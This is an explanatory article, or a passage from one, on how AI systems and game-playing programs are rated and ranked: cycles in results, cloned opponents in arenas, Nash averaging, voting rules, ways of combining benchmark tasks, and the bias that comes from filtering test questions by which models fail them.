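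| Pair that never meets | Final order | Lead of first over last |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | 380 |
| A and B | B, C, A | 260 |
| B and C | C, A, B | 260 |

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. More games on the same schedule therefore make the ratings more stable but no less dependent on the schedule, and stable ratings are not evidence that one number per player is enough.

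### The AlphaGo and Zen cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo's predictions on published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. They looked closely at Zen and two AlphaGo versions, which earlier research had found to form a cycle. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version, the policy version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version. The table gives the first program's win rate in each pairing, with the predictions of Elo and of an extension called multidimensional Elo.

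| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. It ranks the programs in order of their average win rates across their two pairings, which are 65% for the policy version, 55% for the value version and 30% for Zen. The policy version is rated above the value version, which usually beats it, because it won every game against Zen.

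Multidimensional Elo keeps the ordinary rating r and gives each player two further numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds that player i beats player j are

r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j).

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so one player's advantage is the other's equal disadvantage. The term can also represent a cycle. If three players have equal ratings and the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first has an advantage of 0.87 over the second, the second has the same advantage over the third, and the third has it over the first. An advantage of 0.87 corresponds to a win rate of about 70%. More pairs of numbers per player can represent more complicated cycles.

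Across all eight programs, multidimensional Elo reduced the distance between predicted and actual win rates (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement is expected because the extension uses three numbers per player instead of one. Bertrand and colleagues ran a stricter test on artificial results, hiding 20% of the entries and having each method predict them. On a purely cyclic table, the mean squared error was 0.079 for Elo and 0.005 for the extension. On a table that was three quarters transitive, both had an error of 0.010. On a purely transitive table, Elo was almost perfect, while the extension had an error of 0.003. The extra numbers are therefore useful mainly when cycles are large, and using them means losing the single ranking that most users of ratings want.

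### Language models as judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of judge models. They used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge 20 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave to get its preference. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie.

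Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models, ranging from widely separated to closely matched, and counted the prompts in each set on which the verdicts were inconsistent. Inconsistent verdicts include strict cycles and contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of inconsistent prompts among the four sets.

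| Judge | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.2% to 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies therefore depend on counting near-even preferences as ties. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they were most common among the three closely matched models, where they affected 68 prompts. On 67 of these, at least one verdict changed when the two answers were swapped, which is a sign of position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Of the 217 prompts where all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, only one was inconsistent. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but it accounts for nearly all of the inconsistencies among these three models. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but raised the number of inconsistent prompts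 from 68 to 153.

When the results were averaged over all the prompts, none of the 1,140 possible triples among the 20 models formed a cycle. When Xu and colleagues reduced the averaging by keeping only one randomly chosen verdict per comparison, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller violations of additivity remained in the full data. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against it. GPT-4 Turbo won 72%, a difference of 33 Elo points. On 805 prompts, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors if the verdicts are independent wins and losses, so it could be noise.

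The rankings nevertheless depended on the baseline, Xu and colleagues' term for the anchor. They used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% held the same position in a pair of rankings. These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a model that moves up five places shifts five others down by one. Since the averaged results contained no cycle, the changes must come from weaker violations of transitivity or from noise.

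To handle the cycles, Xu and colleagues ran a round robin and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They compared the resulting order with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, with and without a correction for judges' preference for longer answers. The last two columns show how many of the 190 model pairs were in the opposite order to the human ranking.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Kendall's tau, length-corrected | Reversed pairs | Reversed pairs, length-corrected |
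|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 0.821 | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 0.863 | 30 | 13 |

The round robin fixed four or five pairs, while the length correction fixed 17 or 18. The round robin used far more comparisons, so part of its gain may come from less noise rather than from balancing out intransitive verdicts.

To reduce the number of matches, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament in which a new model first meets a random opponent and then the opponents closest to its current rating. A model joining a list of 20 faces 5 opponents instead of all 20, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round robin. But this method uses ratings to choose opponents, and Hamilton and colleagues link that kind of matching to earlier findings that Elo ratings may fail to settle when results are intransitive.

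### Where cycles are common

In many games, the number of cycles depends on how good the players are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the extent of cycles as its width. Both ends are narrow because very weak players lose to almost everyone and very strong ones beat almost everyone. The middle is wide because players of similar strength have different styles that counter one another.

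To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. The players were search programs that looked ahead to different depths, along with some that tried to lose. They then found the mix of players that no single player could beat on average, removed its members as the top layer, and repeated the process on the rest. In a fully transitive game each layer contains one player, whereas rock, paper and scissors together form one layer. The layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. In Blotto, a game that theorists designed for study, the layers instead kept growing towards the top.

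Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy in it signals its identity with its early moves, then deliberately wins or loses depending on its opponent. Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that enormous cycles are common among real players. Cycles can still occur at high levels of skill. A specialised adversary can beat the very strong Go program KataGo but loses to much weaker players.

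### Are cycles too small to matter?

A common reply is that cycles are small compared with the transitive part, so a single rating is good enough. Bertrand and colleagues found support for this in chess. They analysed 4.7 million online games, and the results were fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times. The strategy game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Strong players are overrepresented in both samples, and the spinning-top picture predicts few cycles among them.

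In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) provide the clearest evidence that language-model judges rarely produce strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They had six models compare pairs of texts from two sets that people had already rated, one of 200 school texts and one of 200 student essays. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of the triples for every judge on both sets. Triples in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, made up between 3.6% and 29.3%. These need not be errors, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. However, the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts, which makes strict cycles harder to find. It also ranked texts, not AI systems.

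Other studies find cycles or signs of them. Spearing and colleagues' model, which allows for intransitivity, predicted held-out American League baseball games better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons they studied. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that human votes from Chatbot Arena do not fit a single ranking of the selected models. GPT-4 could still be identified as the best, because voters preferred it to each of the others.

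*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It counted one model as beating another if it did better on at least two of three measures. The measures included accuracy, running time and length of output. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three measures. This shows that conflicting criteria easily produce at least one cycle, but not that cycles are large or frequent. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls intransitivity a central challenge for ranking language models. It cites Xu and colleagues among others, although the averaged results in Xu and colleagues' paper contained no cycle.

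Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure intransitivity. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use a coefficient of consistency, which compares the number of circular triples with the largest number possible. The coefficient is 1 when no triple is circular and 0 when as many as possible are. Each player's number of wins is enough to count the circular triples, because every other triple has exactly one player who beats both others. If five players have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, then 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the 10 triples have no cycle, so 3 are circular. The maximum for five players is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

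This coefficient treats a 51% win rate like a 99% one, so noise among evenly matched players can lower it. Noise can also distort measures based on the size of the cyclic part. With 20 players, the transitive part has 19 free parameters and the cyclic part has 171, so if the log-odds were pure noise of equal size, 90% of their squared total would be cyclic on average. A large cyclic share is meaningful only if it exceeds what noise would produce, or if including the cyclic part improves predictions of new games, as it did in baseball.

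Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts between closely matched items have little effect on the overall ranking. They accept that such pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares the best models, whose performance is close. A 33-point discrepancy like the one involving GPT-4 Turbo can reverse the order of two models 20 points apart, but not of two models 200 points apart.

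## Duplicated opponents and the weighting of tasks

A clone is a copy or near-copy of an opponent or task already in the evaluation. It adds no information, but in a plain average it counts as much as any other entry. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three players in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). The table shows the players' log-odds against each other, and their average log-odds before and after a second copy of C joins.

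| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs copy of C | Average with one C | Average with two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | +1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one C, all three players tie. Adding a copy of C gives A another opponent it loses to and B another it beats, so B's rating moves ahead of A's by 2.3, or about 400 Elo points. That lead implies that B would beat A 91% of the time, but A beats B 99% of the time.

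Clones can distort ratings even without a cycle, if differences in strength do not add up. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With equal numbers of games per pairing, an Elo fit gives A a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because most of the games that determine the ratings are now against B. When differences in strength do add up, copies do not change the differences between Bradley-Terry ratings, given enough games.

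In practice the number of games is limited, so a developer can gain by entering copies of its own model. Suppose two developers each enter one model in an arena and the models are equally good. Each developer has a 50% chance of coming first. If one developer enters two copies, its chance rises to two thirds, because noise in the votes decides which of the three equally good models comes first, and two of them belong to that developer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the lottery-ticket effect and proves that a Bradley-Terry ranking can reward copies even when every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A copy also shifts the other models' ratings up or down by playing against them, but this effect is small when each pair has many votes.

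Arenas are vulnerable to duplicate submissions because their top models are closely matched. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. They propose that each developer also rank its own models. If the fitted ratings contradict that order, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their ratings. A developer with two copies of a model must name one as better. If the other happens to get a higher rating, both receive the named copy's rating, so the developer gains nothing by submitting the second copy.

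### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to make clones harmless without anyone having to identify them. It replaces the equal weights of a plain average with weights from a game played on the results table:

1. Write down the log-odds for every pair of players.
2. Imagine two people who each choose a mix of players, such as half A and half B. The first person's payoff is the average log-odds of the first mix against the second, and the other person loses the same amount.
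3. Find the equilibrium, a mix that no player beats on average. If several mixes qualify, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each player by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the three-player cycle, the equilibrium gives each player a weight of one third, and every score is zero. When the copy of C joins, any division of C's third between the two copies is still an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each copy a sixth. A's score is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6, which is still zero. Copying any player leaves the scores unchanged in the same way, because every player has the same log-odds against both copies, so only the copies' combined weight affects the scores.

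If ratings explain all the results, Nash averaging puts all the weight on the best player, and everyone's score is their log-odds against that player. The best player is then in effect the anchor. This is a poor choice when data is limited, as o3 was in the test of 22 anchors.

A benchmark can be treated as a game in which one person chooses a mix of AI systems to get a high score and another chooses a mix of tasks to keep that score low. Each system's final score is its average over the equilibrium mix of tasks. Copies of a task split the weight that the task would get alone, just as copies of a player do.

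In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to a suite of Atari video games widely used to test learning programs. They took published scores for 20 agents on 54 games and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The agents included a human baseline, a program that moved at random, and well-known programs such as DQN and Rainbow. Several agents, including the human, tied for first place, although researchers had reported better-than-human performance on these games. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the suite was skewed towards games that the programs of the time played well.

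The method produces the tie, because it gives the same score to every agent with a positive weight at equilibrium. The human's place among those agents is still informative, since it means that no program did better on the hardest mix of games. The result describes the programs of 2018, and DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark in 2020.

### Objections to Nash averaging

Nash averaging can give no weight to most of the data. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight programs playing 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four of the games. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of practical task, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

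The weights also depend on which agents take part. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player to the eight Atari programs, four games again received all the weight, but only Breakout had been among the four weighted before. One of the programs that had tied for first place dropped out of the tie, and the human joined it. Nash averaging removes the effect of exact copies, but adding a different agent can still change how the existing agents compare.

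It also prevents evaluators from making coding count twice by entering the coding task twice, because the method treats the second entry as redundant. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users may have good reasons to disagree with the method's weights. A hospital, for example, might want weights that match its own work, regardless of which tasks separate the models.

Finally, a small change in the results can make the equilibrium jump. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a number ε sets the strength of the transitive part of the results. A's log-odds are 1 + ε against B and 2ε − 1 against C, and B's are 1 + ε against C. As long as ε is below one half, C is favored against A, the results form a cycle, and all three players score zero. Just above one half, A is favored against both rivals and the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B's score then drops from 0 to about −1.5, its log-odds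 against A. Raising A's win rate against C from 49.9% to 50.1% is enough to move B from a tie for first place to last place by a wide margin. Few evaluations have enough data to tell those two win rates apart.

### Voting rules and deviation ratings

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores from different tasks then need no common scale. (Without rescaling, Nash averaging would put all its weight on the Atari game Skiing, where scores are large negative numbers.)

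The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, also finds an equilibrium, but it uses a different table. Each entry is the number of tasks on which one agent does better than another, minus the number on which it does worse. An agent that beats each of the others on more tasks than it loses gets all the weight and wins. Otherwise, several agents share the weight. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the result, but each task still counts as a vote, and evaluators can give some tasks more votes than others.

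Voting gave steadier results than Nash averaging. All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tested put Rainbow first among the eight Atari programs, and adding the human and the random player left the order of the original eight almost unchanged. GPT-4 came first on AgentBench under every rule. But voting ignores margins, so a lead of one point on a task counts as much as a lead of fifty. It also counts duplicated tasks more than once, so someone still has to check for them.

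*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still takes the size of the margins into account and keeps the protection against duplicated tasks. It describes a benchmark as a game with three players. Two choose models, and each gains the amount by which its model outscores the other's on the task. The third chooses the task and gains the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead. The weight therefore goes to tasks that separate models, while Nash averaging favours tasks that are hard for all of them.

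Games with three players can have many equilibria that imply different ratings, so Marris and colleagues use a broader kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint choices, here two models and a task, from which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed choice. A model's deviation rating is the average change in payoff from always switching to that model, and it is never above zero. To calculate the ratings, they find the distribution that minimizes the largest of these changes, fix the ratings that reach this limit, and repeat for the rest. Cloning a model or task only repeats a condition that the distribution already meets, so the ratings stay the same.

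On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings instead put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in joint first place. Each was strong on a different task, for example Gemini on summarising and GPT-4o on word-grouping puzzles. Marris and colleagues consider a tie the right answer when no model is best at everything. A buyer who mostly needs summaries would disagree, but neither deviation ratings nor Nash averaging lets that buyer set the task weights. Deviation ratings are supported mainly by proofs that they have certain properties. The LiveBench analysis does not test whether they predict performance on new tasks better than an average does.

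### The Borda count and arena rankings

Arenas use neither of these methods. When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by their average win rate, which makes it equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it, so its total is its number of pairwise wins.

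The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. A well-known weakness is that adding a candidate can change which of the others wins. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A and 45 prefer A to B, so B wins by 55 points to 45. A third candidate, C, then joins. The 55 voters rank the three B, A, C, and the 45 rank them A, C, B. A now wins by 145 points (55 + 90) to 110, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Each further copy of C adds another 100 points to A's total and only 55 to B's.

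Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how much adding duplicated opponents can change rankings in an arena. They used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the other model whose copies would help it most, added ten copies with the same results as the original, and refitted the ratings. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most gains were between 1 and 7 places. Models rated just below a cluster of others tended to rise the most, because a few extra rating points moved them past several rivals.

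The average model in the data had about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies of it would add over a third to the total number of comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a more ordinary change, including or excluding one family of real models, such as all the Claude models. This moved other models by up to 1 to 4 places relative to each other. Removing the same number of comparisons at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all of them.

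The mix of prompts can matter as much as the mix of opponents. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 results from the language in which a model ranked highest, models rose by up to 15 places, as Reka Core did when more Hungarian prompts moved it from 33rd to 18th. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models rose by up to 14 places. With both extra copies and a changed language mix, the largest gain was 45 places.

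These are the largest shifts the researchers could find, so they do not show how wrong a typical ranking is. Luck may also explain part of the language results. A language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify, the added results were copies of existing ones, and each model's result used its best language out of about 40. A model that happened to do well in a few Hungarian comparisons would look strong in Hungarian and then receive thousands of copies of those results. Rankings in larger arenas are harder to shift, but only in proportion to the arena's size. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the data in the study.

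One remedy for a skewed prompt mix is to group similar prompts and weight the groups equally, but someone has to decide what the groups are. To limit the effect of duplicated models, Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It is based on a variant of the Borda count in which first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. The largest gain in rank from adding ten copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

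### Four ways to combine tasks

A benchmark with many tasks also needs a rule for turning the results into one ranking. Four common choices are:

- **Mean:** the average score across tasks.
- **Median:** the middle score when a model's scores are in order.
- **Mean win rate:** the share of rivals that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it gives the same ranking as the Borda count.
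- **Pairwise majority:** one model ranks above another if it does better on more than half of the tasks.

The rules can disagree completely. In this invented example, each one puts a different model first.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate | Rivals beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 58 | 28 | 38 | 60 | 99 | **56.6** | 58 | 27% | 0 |
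| Q | 60 | 30 | 40 | 62 | 60 | 50.4 | **60** | 47% | 1 |
| R | 62 | 32 | 42 | 70 | 50 | 51.2 | 50 | **67%** | 2 |
| S | 64 | 34 | 44 | 50 | 40 | 46.4 | 44 | 60% | **3** |

P has the highest mean because of one very high score, but it comes last on the first three tasks. S wins every majority comparison because it leads on those three tasks, but its margins there are small and it comes last on the other two, so it has the lowest mean. R has the best win rate because it is first or second on four tasks. Q has the best median because three of its scores are 60 or more.

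R's lead also depends on the other models in the table. Without P and Q, S has a win rate of 60% against R and takes first place, although neither model's scores have changed. Pairwise majority avoids this problem because it compares R and S using only their own scores, but it can produce a cycle, in which case it gives no ranking.

Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about elections, shows that some such defect is unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for benchmarks that use only each task's ranking of the models. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can do all of the following: produce a ranking from any set of results, put one model above another whenever it ranks higher on every task, prevent any single task from determining the whole ranking, and order any two models without regard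 to the others.

The theorem covers every possible set of results, but real results may be easier to rank. *Beyond Arrow* cites a condition from the economist Amartya Sen under which pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking. In every group of three models, there must be one that never places first among the three on any task, or never places second, or never places last. The invented table meets this condition, and pairwise majority gives the order S, R, Q, P.

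HELM, a widely used collection of language-model tests, first used the mean win rate because its tests had different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, its HELM Capabilities version switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### How many datasets decide first place

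For each of the four rules, Gordienko and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of datasets on which each model would need a perfect score to take first place, with all other scores unchanged. The table gives the median across 22 models for MMLU and 4,507 models for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
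| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |

The mean win rate is the most robust by this measure because a perfect score on one dataset can at most beat every rival on that dataset, and the size of the margin doesn't count. Under the mean score, a weak model can gain a lot from a few datasets where its scores were low.

These medians describe typical models, most of which start well below the top. Strong models need changes on fewer datasets, and the order of the rules can change. On BIG-Bench Hard, five datasets or fewer were enough for about 1% of the models under the mean or median, 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, they were enough for 14% under the mean, 9% under the median and 5% under the other two rules. That 5% is just one of the 22 models, the current leader, which needs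 no changes. The study assumes perfect scores on the chosen datasets and no losses elsewhere, so real changes of the same kind would usually have to cover more datasets.

Zhang and Hardt tested how far the overall rankings in 18 existing benchmarks can move when each task's own ordering of the models stays the same. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they mixed random labels into some of the tasks. This brings all models' scores on a task closer together, so the task has less influence on the average. For eleven benchmarks that use rankings or win rates, they added weaker models. In one HELM ranking, adding the other 80% of the models changed the order of the top 20%.

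In both groups, the more diverse benchmarks, meaning those whose tasks ranked the models more differently, were also more sensitive. A benchmark that consists of one task repeated many times has a perfectly stable ranking, because no reweighting can change it, but it measures only one thing. When tasks rank the models differently, the overall ranking depends on how much each task counts. Stability alone is therefore not a sign of quality, since an evaluator could increase it by filling a benchmark with copies of the same task. The sensitivity figures are also worst cases, because they come from a search for the changes that would move the ranking most.

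When most tasks produce similar rankings, a small subset can approximate the whole benchmark. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried to choose such subsets using descriptions of the datasets, without the benchmark's results. One of their methods starts with the least typical dataset and keeps adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. On 112 datasets for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, their best method needed only five datasets to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full ranking.

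Random subsets did almost as well. The table shows the correlation with the full ranking, averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets.

| Field | Datasets | Models | Random subsets | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Language | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Product and media recommendations | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Careful selection helped in the first two fields but not in the third, where the available descriptions were of little use for predicting which models would do well. A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right winner either. On the language tasks, the method with the best overall correlation did worse than random subsets on mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the top of the list (0.44 against 0.64). A subset that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces its weighting. If a third of the 112 datasets were near-copies of one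 another, the best subset by this standard would give them the same influence as they have in the full set.

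## Test questions kept because models failed them

Once the best models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU by early 2025. Benchmark builders often respond by running current models on a large pool of candidate questions and discarding the ones the models solve. One such method, a panel filter, keeps only the questions that few models on a chosen panel answer correctly, so the selection depends on which models are on the panel.

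Benchmarks vary in how strictly they filter out questions that models can answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes every question that more than four of eight models answered correctly, according to *MMLU-Pro* (2024). BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of a programming benchmark, requires, among other criteria, that fewer than half of a panel of models solve each task. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, a question went to human reviewers only if the models on the panel failed it, which for multiple-choice questions meant doing worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

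*APEX-Accounting* (2026) gives a typical reason for filtering. Leading models did so well on its 599 candidate tasks that their scores barely differed, so the builders kept only the ten groups of tasks that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, the question writers discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models got right, and the paper warns that this probably biases the results against those models.

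### A filter with one model

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 others. Its expected score on all 1,000 is 50%. A test builder runs A once on every question and keeps the ones it fails. On average, 50 of these come from the first group and 450 from the second.

A scores 0% by construction on the answers that the builder used for filtering. In a fresh run, A solves about 45 of the 50 strong questions and 45 of the 450 weak ones, or 18% of the 500. This rise is an example of regression to the mean. When people select results for being extreme, some of the extremeness is due to luck, which does not repeat.

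A second model, B, is as able as A and also has 500 strong and 500 weak questions. Its score on the kept questions depends on how many of its strong questions are also strong questions for A.

| Model and run | All 1,000 questions | The 500 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, answers used for filtering | 50% | 0% |
| A, fresh run | 50% | 18% |
| B, same strong questions as A | 50% | 18% |
| B, shares three quarters of A's strong questions | 50% | 34% |
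| B, strengths unrelated to A's | 50% | 50% |

A model with unrelated strengths therefore appears 32 points better than A, although the two are equally good on the full set. (If B were strong exactly where A is weak, it would score 82%.)

Running A more often before filtering fixes only part of this. If the builder keeps a question only when A fails it three times in a row, hardly any questions that A usually gets right survive through bad luck, and a fresh run by A scores 10%. But a model B whose strengths are unrelated to A's still scores 50%, because the remaining questions were chosen for A's weaknesses.

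### Early evidence from adversarial filtering

Researchers studied the same problem before large chatbots existed, under the name adversarial filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding tests against each of 18 models. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the filtering model's internal representation of each example. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly, and repeats this until few examples qualify for removal.

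Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model, and filtering with stronger models made them harder still. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three labels gives 33%.

The models' ranking depended on which model filtered the questions. A model usually fell several places when it shared a pretrained base model with the filter, and it never rose. Phang and colleagues suggest that chance explains some of the other changes, because a few lucky answers can move a model several places when all scores lie between 35% and 45%.

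They also found that filtering tends to keep questions on which people disagree. Each MNLI example had labels from five annotators, who agreed less on the examples that survived, especially when the filtering model was strong. Some of these examples may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with several models might spread the penalty more evenly, but would still favour examples on which people disagree.

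### Why a panel member's own vote cannot help it

Li, whose audit of excluded tasks appeared in the first section, also studied what happens when several models vote on which questions to keep. Suppose a panel of four models keeps a question if at most one of them solves it. Model A's vote changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. In that case, the question is kept if A fails it and removed if A solves it.

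To put a number on this, compare the set kept with A on the panel to the set kept when an outside model takes A's seat. Let n be the size of the set kept with A. Let e be the number of questions that stay only when A votes, f the number that stay only when the outside model votes, and s A's score on the set kept without its vote. A's vote then lowers its score by

(e × s + f × (1 − s)) / n.

Neither term can be negative, so A's vote can never raise A's score, whatever the panel, the threshold or the questions. For example, say the panel keeps 100 questions when A votes, and A solves 40 of them. If, without A's vote, the set loses 5 questions that A failed and gains 8 that A solved, A solves 48 of 103, or 46.6%. A's vote therefore lowers its score by 6.6 percentage points.

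The proof requires that the same answers be used to decide which questions to keep and to calculate the score. If A answers the questions again, the direction of the distortion is no longer certain, although A will usually still be at a disadvantage if it tends to fail the same questions.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels of models from stored results. The BigCodeBench data covered 124 models on 1,140 programming tasks, and the MMLU data covered 75 systems. Li filtered the BigCodeBench data with the rules of BigCodeBench-Hard and the MMLU data with those of MMLU-Pro. Each trial produced two test sets, one with an outside model replacing the panel member under study and one with an outside model replacing another member. The penalty is the difference between the studied member's scores on the two sets.

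With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.1 points on BigCodeBench and 6.5 on MMLU. The loss on BigCodeBench was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, falling to 0.4 points with 96 models. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 9.8 points with four models to 1.0 with 64.

Each model's vote counts for less in a larger panel, but the panel may also include more models from the same line, such as Llama or Qwen. When Li replaced a member along with the other models in its line, the MMLU penalty on panels of 64 was about 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 when only the member was replaced. The part of the penalty that came from related models did not shrink as panels grew.

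The penalty also extended to answers that were not used in the vote. BigCodeBench has two prompt formats, one with a detailed description of the code and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When panels of eight voted with their answers to the detailed prompts, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short prompts. The second penalty was about a third of the first across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and also when the formats were swapped. Luck in the votes cannot explain that third, because it was measured on answers that were not used in the vote. The other two thirds may come from luck or from weaknesses that appear in only one format.

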